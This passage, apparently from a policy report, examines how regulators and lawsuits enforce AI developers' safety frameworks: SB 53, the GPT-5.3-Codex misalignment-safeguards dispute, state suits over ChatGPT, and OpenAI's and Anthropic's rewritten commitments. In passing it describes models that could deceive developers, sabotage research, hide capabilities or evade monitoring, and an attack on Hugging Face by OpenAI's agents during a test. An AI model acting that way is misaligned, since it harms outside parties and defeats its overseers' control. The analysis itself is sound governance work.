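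OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer had identified. As of late November 2026, no court had ruled on either claim.

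### Regulators who act after release

Bonta and Jennings had leverage because OpenAI was waiting for their consent. Once a product is on the market, the company usually loses nothing by letting an investigation drag on. A regulator can change that by suspending the product until the company makes changes, as Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did with ChatGPT in 2023.

On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, did not properly inform the people concerned and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The two sides held a video call on 5 April, and a week later the Garante published conditions with deadlines. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to having their data used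 for training, and ask users to confirm their age.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after OpenAI had blocked it. The talks took somewhat longer than those over Anthropic's shutdown in 2026, but here the public knew what the regulator wanted before the company agreed to it. The Garante kept its investigation open, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and told it to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was disproportionate at nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the period. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

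By the time the Garante lost the later penalty, it had already obtained most of the changes it wanted. Its temporary order worked because ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy until OpenAI complied, and nobody had to decide first whether the Garante was right about the law. That made the order quick, but it also meant OpenAI had to change its product based on a legal position no court had yet tested.

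British and European regulators investigated the social network X but did not suspend Grok, the xAI chatbot built into it. Around the turn of 2026, users got Grok to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and children without the subjects' consent. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission up to 6 per cent.

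X changed the product before either regulator had decided anything. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying users, which critics said put a price on abuse. Five days later it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Bonta opened his own investigation the same day, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported, and soon sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. Nobody can say whether public anger, the regulators or threats of new laws led the company to act, because all three came within the same two weeks.

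Ofcom welcomed the changes but continued its investigation. In early February it said that it was still gathering evidence, which could take months, and that it could not investigate images made with the separate Grok app because of how the act covers chatbots. The Commission has no legal deadline for finishing its investigation. The British, European and Californian investigations were all still open in mid-February, when Reuters published *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

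The Commission could still end its case against X by accepting commitments similar to OpenAI's undertakings. The Digital Services Act allows it to make a company's commitments binding and then fine the company for breaking them, without first proving the original offence. Until the Commission does this, X's changes are voluntary, and X could reverse them.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and restored access on 1 February, after X sent the government a letter describing the steps it was taking against misuse. Officials said they would block Grok again if they found new violations.

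## Published safety policies used as evidence against their authors

Ofcom and the European Commission could investigate X over Grok without showing that the company had broken a promise, because statutes already set its duties. American officials have fewer AI statutes, so they often start from what a developer has written about its own conduct. California has gone further by allowing its attorney general, since January 2026, to seek penalties from a large developer that does not follow its own safety framework.

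### What a written promise adds

A broken promise is easier to prove than a reckless release because a critic can quote the company's own words. The accusation is also more serious, since a company that advertises a precaution it never took has misled people, while a careless one may have made an honest mistake. A state can sue over the misleading claim before anyone gets hurt. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI answers the company's web page on parental controls in ChatGPT with a first numbered paragraph consisting of the words "Not so".

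Exact wording also protects companies, because a charge that a company broke its policy fails if the policy doesn't cover the release. People then argue about what the policy means instead of whether the model is dangerous, and the company can claim to know what it means because it wrote the policy.

### How a voluntary policy becomes binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers, the security of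 model weights and the risks from models that their own staff use.

| What a large developer must do | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Publish a materially changed framework and justify the change | Within 30 days | The public |
| Summarise its risk assessments, their results and the part outside testers played | By the time it releases a new model | The public, usually in the system card |
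| Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same office, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases |

A large developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out unsupervised.

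The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature committee analysis, and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Failing to comply with one's own framework is a separate violation and has no such exemption. A company that honestly misreads its framework could therefore avoid a penalty for claiming that it complied but still owe one for not complying.

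Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a watchdog group that finds a breach has to persuade him to act. He may also learn of breaches from developers' employees, because SB 53 forbids developers to stop staff responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents from reporting violations to him, or to punish them for doing so. The fines are small for the companies, since $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest developer that counts as large.

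The other route is consumer protection law, which needs no special statute on AI because state laws against deceptive business practices already apply to misleading claims about a chatbot. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) notes that Florida can ask for up to $10,000 per violation. These laws suit advertising better than safety frameworks, because hardly any customers read a framework before subscribing. SB 53 fills that gap by not requiring the attorney general to show that a framework misled any buyer.

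### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, and that it treated the model as High because it could not rule this out.

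Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had left out the misalignment safeguards that its framework requires for such a model. These safeguards protect against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or hiding what it can do, whereas most cyber safeguards stop people from misusing a model.

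The disputed passage is a table row in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that covers models rated High for cybersecurity. One column describes the risks and the next lists the safeguards. Part of the risk column concerns models that could evade OpenAI's monitoring or break out of the closed environments in which it runs them. That part begins with a reference to long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. There is no reference to autonomy in the safeguards column.

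| Wording of the framework | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards column: "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for "large-scale internal deployment" | The duty applies to every model that is High for cybersecurity | The duty applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
| Risk column: "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model could defeat OpenAI's controls | The phrase does not limit the duty | The phrase limits the duty |
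| Definition of long-range autonomy | OpenAI cannot prove that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks it | Substitute tests and internal experts found that the model lacks it |

OpenAI had raised the problem itself in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It said it had intended the narrower meaning and promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

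The safeguards column favours the Midas Project's position. OpenAI attached conditions to some of its entries, so that safeguards against misuse apply to external deployment, for instance, and safeguards against misalignment apply to large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted a condition about autonomy, it could have written one there.

But the words "internal deployment" also narrow the complaint. Under this row, releasing the model to the public required safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI had built a set of these. Any breach was in letting its own staff use the model widely without misalignment safeguards. OpenAI can hardly deny that use, because its system card describes a monitoring system for all internal use of Codex through its standard software. OpenAI also concedes there that this monitoring, which is not in real time, would not be adequate for a safeguards report on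 internal risks. If the Midas Project reads the row correctly, OpenAI has come close to admitting the breach.

Another table in the framework covers capabilities that OpenAI is still learning to measure, including long-range autonomy. The autonomy entry calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report on any model that is High or Critical in any of the main risk categories. Read literally, this covers GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not the model is autonomous. But the column is headed "Potential response", so OpenAI could argue that the report is required only after it finds autonomy in a model. The literal reading would also have required a report on each earlier model that OpenAI treated as High for biology, beginning with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Either OpenAI never understood the entry that way, or the requirement had already applied for months before anyone complained.

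The strongest support for OpenAI's reading is the framework's method for choosing safeguards. The company identifies plausible ways a deployment could cause the harm, then picks safeguards for each. A model that cannot act alone for long cannot defeat OpenAI's controls in the way the risk column describes, so a safeguard against that would do nothing. Yet OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it might make to show that it has protected itself against a misaligned model. This suggests that a lack of autonomy is something to demonstrate in a safeguards report rather than a reason not to write one.

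Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. This slightly overstates their clarity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating but qualifies this with "probably". The framework as a whole supports the Midas Project's reading, though a judge could find OpenAI's reasonable.

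Even on OpenAI's own reading of its policy, the company had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI admits in the system card that it has no robust test and relies on substitutes, but it also reports there that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the government testing body, saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But the security firm Irregular's *Model Evaluation* records persistent weaknesses in long-horizon planning, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios.

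OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because its tests had not shown any. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, either reading of its policy would have required the safeguards.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding the missing condition to its framework before the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because, he said, a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, and only has to avoid violating it or lying about it. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied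 with the law.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No state action over the complaint appears to have become public since. The office may have accepted OpenAI's explanation, or it may have decided that a fine of at most $1 million per violation did not justify a lawsuit over an unclear table. Bonta's November suit over the Hugging Face break-in rests on other laws. The first public complaint under SB 53 has therefore produced no ruling on what the clause means to guide other developers with ambiguous frameworks.

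### Eight states sue over ChatGPT

State attorneys general have made more use of consumer protection law. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies to demand stronger chatbot safeguards. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that they cited at least six deaths. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) describes claims of negligence, product liability and deceptive practices.

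Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) summarises their claims that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others, and that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, had written to OpenAI in August about the Hugging Face break-in.

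These suits concern what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT, not what it wrote in its safety framework. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI promoted the chatbot as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. Field (2026), in *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks*, reports that the attorneys general accuse the company of knowingly misleading the public. On the deception claim, a state can focus on the difference between what OpenAI said and what it knew, whereas families who sue over a death have to connect the chatbot to that death. The 2025 letter may help the states, because OpenAI cannot easily say it did not know about dangers that 42 attorneys general had described to it in writing.

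Each state sued in its own courts. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that West Virginia sued eight OpenAI entities in a county court, and that Nebraska relied partly on a state law on the design of online services for children. OpenAI therefore faces several judges who may disagree, and a settlement with one state would not by itself end the other cases. The attorneys general come from both parties, which makes it harder to dismiss the suits as partisan. Kris Kobach of Kansas said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for a federal law.

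The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. More surprisingly, Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. This demand has little to do with advertising a chatbot to parents, but it resembles a promise in OpenAI's own framework to halt development of any model that reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could not rewrite a court order the way it can rewrite its framework.

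OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company had introduced protections for different age groups, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and would keep improving them. "No system is perfect," he said. OpenAI also offered to work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry. The response is a reasonable defence against a charge of carelessness but a weaker one against a charge of deception, because a company that knows its system is imperfect still has to explain why it called the system safe.

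The allegations in the eight suits remain unproven. No court appears to have ruled on any of the suits by early December 2026, when the lawyers Taylor, Friedman and Matelis described the states' strategy in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026).

### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

If a state can fine a company for breaking a precise promise but not for leaving the promise out, the company's lawyers have reason to leave it out. Suppose a developer's framework could either promise that four outside experts will test every model for 30 days or say that the developer will "involve outside experts where appropriate". If the developer stops a test after 20 days because of a rival's launch, it risks a penalty under the first wording but probably not under the second. The public would learn less from the vague wording, and the developer might test no more carefully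 than before.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that ambiguity in a safety policy can benefit the company that wrote it, even when nobody planned it. OpenAI's unclear table could be read in a way that meant the company had complied. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, which gives the writer a reason to be clear. No court has decided whether the same principle applies to a safety framework under SB 53.

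Defenders of the law can reply that it sets a minimum. A large developer must publish a framework covering all ten subjects, so it cannot stay silent on any of them. It must also publicly justify any material change, which makes it harder to drop a promise unnoticed. The law does less to prevent vagueness, because the developer mostly has to describe its own approach and the legislature did not specify how strict that approach must be. A company could meet the duty to cover outside testing by stating accurately that it uses outside testers when it sees fit.

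A company that replaces exact promises with broad reassurance takes on a different legal risk. Eight states are suing OpenAI over claims as vague as "safe". American courts sometimes excuse general boasts as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on, so OpenAI may still benefit from having been imprecise.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the best evidence that liability changes what companies promise. OpenAI designates it as the company's framework for the purposes of SB 53 and designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older Preparedness Framework still contained its internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". TensorFeed (2026), a website about AI, reports that Anthropic made a similar split in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. If courts accept these labels, a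 company that breaks one of its more ambitious promises does not violate its legal framework.

The attorney general could make two arguments against such a company. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework arguably fits that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer publishes about how it manages catastrophic risk, though the company could plead good faith. But the split has an innocent explanation, because OpenAI wrote the new document partly to satisfy European rules, and one text for several regulators is convenient.

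The vague wording also predates the liability. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the April 2025 text demands, encourages, discourages or allows, and its title states its conclusion. The paper was published in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI therefore didn't need the threat of a $1 million fine to avoid firm commitments, although it may have anticipated regulation.

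Liability could also lead companies to make clearer but narrower promises. OpenAI's proposed revision to the disputed clause would write the autonomy condition into the text. Outsiders could then more easily tell whether the company had kept its promise, but the promise would apply to fewer models.

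## Companies that rewrite the commitment

Any developer can end a dispute over a safety commitment by rewriting the commitment. OpenAI's promised revision, for example, would settle the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex for later models. Critics of later releases can then no longer cite a broken rule, which lowers *p*, the chance that their pressure succeeds. The company gets most of the criticism in one burst, when people compare the old text with the new.

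OpenAI and Anthropic have made three such changes since October 2024, and OpenAI has announced a fourth.

| Date | Framework | Old commitment | New text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 (critics noticed in May 2025) | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.0 | Anthropic will "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | Levels are sets of safeguards, and Anthropic need not define the next one in full beforehand |
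| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI will not release a model that poses more than a medium risk | If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Anthropic will pause training if its safeguards fall behind its models | Anthropic recommends strict safeguards to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
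| Announced 18 August 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | None published by early December 2026 |

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework "a living document". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the April 2025 version dropped the medium-risk limit. OpenAI can now release a model that reaches the High threshold once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This change was smaller than it sounds because the old limit already took safeguards into account. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests with the safeguards switched on. It now considers that method flawed and assesses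 each safeguard separately.

The clause about rivals caused more alarm. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened and judge that lowering its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to back up that claim.

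Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's filter stops 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter stops 60 per cent. Attackers will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter filter annoys its customers and protects hardly anyone. OpenAI could lower its standard to 70 per cent and still be more careful than the rival.

When other developers adopt the same clause, each can point to the 60 per cent filter, settle slightly above it and honestly say that its own reduction made little difference. The least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, wrote on LinkedIn that the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said the race to the bottom was speeding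 up.

OpenAI's best reply is that it could always have rewritten the whole framework, and that the clause at least requires it to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Critics can answer that OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. Outsiders may receive the information afterwards but have no part in the decision.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company's updated Preparedness Framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. OpenAI left this change out of its own list of 12 key changes. Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new structure as more sensible but says the text "isn't much of a commitment",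 because OpenAI had not said how certain it must be that its safeguards work.

### Anthropic's undefined safety level

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter measures at each level. In its first policy, from September 2023, it promised to define each level before its models reached the one below. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Critics asked what had happened to the definition of ASL-4.

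Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy described the capabilities that would require ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching ASL-4, and the current policy had none. Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. That claim is harder to check because the company has not published the tests that would trigger ASL-4.

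Anthropic discussed the removal of the promise in a marked-up PDF linked from the version history page on its website, but did not point it out in the version history itself.

Another amendment took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4. Anthropic's version history (2026) describes it as a minor revision to a footnote. ASL-3 security already had an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals a model's weights, so ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against them. There may have been good technical reasons for the change, but a company that narrows a requirement just before it first has to meet it will struggle to prove that convenience played no part.

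### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to stop training if it could not. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) substantially changed that commitment by separating what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is clearest for models that could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a state could not cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic's own promises are to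 complete ambitious research projects on security, keep logs of all critical development work and publish what it finds, all of which a developer could do without meeting the recommendation.

Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for improving its safeguards. These are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic will publish how well it meets them. It also introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, in which it explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Outside experts are meant to review these reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

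Anthropic's main argument was that safety is a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others continued, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". In *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco noted that the company announced the change in the same week as a Pentagon ultimatum over its limits on military use, but they found no clear link between the two.

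How much a developer achieves by pausing alone depends on its lead. If its nearest rival continues at the same speed, the pause delays the next dangerous capability by the length of the lead or the length of the pause, whichever is shorter. A company with a six-month lead that pauses for four months delays the capability by four months. With a one-month lead, the same pause delays it by only one month, and the company spends the other three months behind its rival. Anthropic's argument is therefore strong for long pauses in a close race and much weaker for short pauses by a leader.

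Futurism argued that Anthropic was giving up the chance to lead by example, and that the political climate it complained about could change. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them. This gives Futurism's objection some support, since one company's promise evidently can affect what others do. But a framework requires little of a company until a model reaches a threshold, so the 11 adoptions do not show that anyone would have joined Anthropic in a pause.

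Other critics concluded, more harshly, that a promise a company drops once it becomes burdensome never bound anyone. The best answer comes from GovAI, which considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice. A false promise is also harmful because it may lead legislators to think a problem is under control. GovAI does not conclude that the new policy is an improvement. It thinks that depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react.

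In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The addition addresses the belief among some readers that the company had ruled out pausing, but it does not commit the company to pause.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI told journalists that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the attack by its agents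 and the findings about Astra had made the work more urgent.

OpenAI argues that its safety framework needs rewriting because the old rules were guesses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, though OpenAI revised it heavily in 2025. The attack on Hugging Face supports OpenAI's argument, because most of the framework's safeguards apply before a release, while the agents did their damage during a test. In The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

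No new framework appears to have become public by early December 2026. OpenAI gave no date in August, though it said that it intended to involve outside organisations. In the meantime it has described its requirements in blog posts:

- It monitors all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
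- It wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and wrote in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that it was still working on a framework for this.
- It considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

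Some of the rules in OpenAI's blog posts are stricter than anything in its framework. But the framework's revision procedure doesn't cover blog posts, so OpenAI can change those rules with even less formality. In July, OpenAI also split up the team that ran the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks and that no single team has a full view of the risks.

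In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026 it decided that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model without having updated the framework. The 2025 statement was weaker than a promise, but it was specific enough for outsiders to see that OpenAI had not done what it said it expected to do.

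The duty to halt development is harder to assess. The 2025 framework gives example safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out what a Critical model needs and announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August but continued other work on Astra. The company can argue in its defense that in August it only suspected the model was Critical, and that the framework does not say where it must specify the safeguards.

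Critics can answer that OpenAI published the standard on the same day it said Astra had met it. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of jailbreak attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are only one layer of protection, but OpenAI had not published a required rate beforehand, so nobody outside the company can say whether 91.5 per cent was a pass.

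### Why the conditions have to come first

A company that rewrites a safety promise usually says that it has learned something or that its rivals have changed the situation. Its critics say that keeping the promise had become expensive. The rewrite alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a safety rule tends to look mistaken at about the time it starts to cost the company money.

If a developer states in advance when it will relax a safeguard, outsiders can check whether critics are right to call a later change a broken promise. Suppose a developer writes in January that it will relax its filter only if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without one. If the developer relaxes its filter in June, it has kept its promise only if a rival had already released such a model. If it keeps the filter even after such a release, it has shown more restraint than it promised.

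Anthropic's defenders say it did state such a condition. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The earlier warning is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic broke an absolute promise, since it shows that the commitments were conditional.

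In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic described the danger of one developer pausing while others carried on, then wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". It changed the rule because it thought the situation likely. Changing a rule before a particular model depends on it has some merit. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Critics can argue from this that the old policy was about to become burdensome, and Anthropic can argue that the threshold was too vague to use.

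The claim that early rules were guesses is also hard to check. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also dropped a requirement to leave a sixfold safety margin for growth in its models between tests, because its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. Dropping the margin seems to reflect a real discovery about what tests can do. The longer interval may reflect a lesson about quality, or it may have been a convenient way to stop missing deadlines. Anthropic had not said beforehand what would justify extending it.

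A condition is worth little when a company introduces it together with the decision it justifies, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. OpenAI explained that mass manipulation did not meet its criteria for the dangers it tracks, which include being measurable and causing severe harm that is immediate or irreversible, but it introduced those criteria in the same version that removed the category. The decision may still have been sound, since one safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release.

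Conditions also differ in what they require when a company can't find out what its rivals are doing. Under OpenAI's clause, strict safeguards are the default, and the company has to confirm that a rival is careless before relaxing them. Anthropic made the looser plan its default in version 3.0 and promised to follow its stricter recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, so without that confidence it may keep to the looser plan.

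At the start of December 2026, OpenAI complained that it had to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards that would require every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed set levels of capability. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki acknowledged that developers' scores are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own scores. Altman and Brockman also left open who would enforce the limits.

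### Who can change a framework

Stated conditions are of little use if a company can quietly delete them, so the procedure for revisions matters as much as the text.

| | Who decides | How readers learn what changed | Notice before the change applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal group; the board can reverse the decision | A list of 12 key changes | None required |
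| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025 | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Version history, and marked-up texts for some versions | None for version 3.0 |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The new text and a justification | None; the developer has 30 days after the change to publish |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little power to resist the company's leaders, who appoint its members for one year at a time. OpenAI's framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", so the leaders can decide without it. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to hold itself accountable. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, but these new powers do not include a veto over changes to the policy.

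The easiest protection against quiet changes is a marked-up text that shows every deletion and insertion. Anthropic's version history, as it stood in May 2026, links one for each of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, the largest rewrite. The two documents were almost entirely different, so a comparison would have been hard to read, and Anthropic explained its reasons in a separate post. Still, readers had less help with version 3.0 than with the smaller revisions. The revisions have also been frequent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fifth version in less than five months.

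None of the three procedures gives the public any warning. OpenAI has to tell California 21 days before its foundation agrees to certain changes in the company's structure, but it can rewrite its safety framework without notice, as Google did with its weapons pledge. A notice period would help most when a model is close to a threshold. The invented developer raised its required ratio from 2 to 2.5 two weeks before releasing a model with a ratio of 2.3. If the change had taken effect only after 90 days, the model would still have needed the filter.

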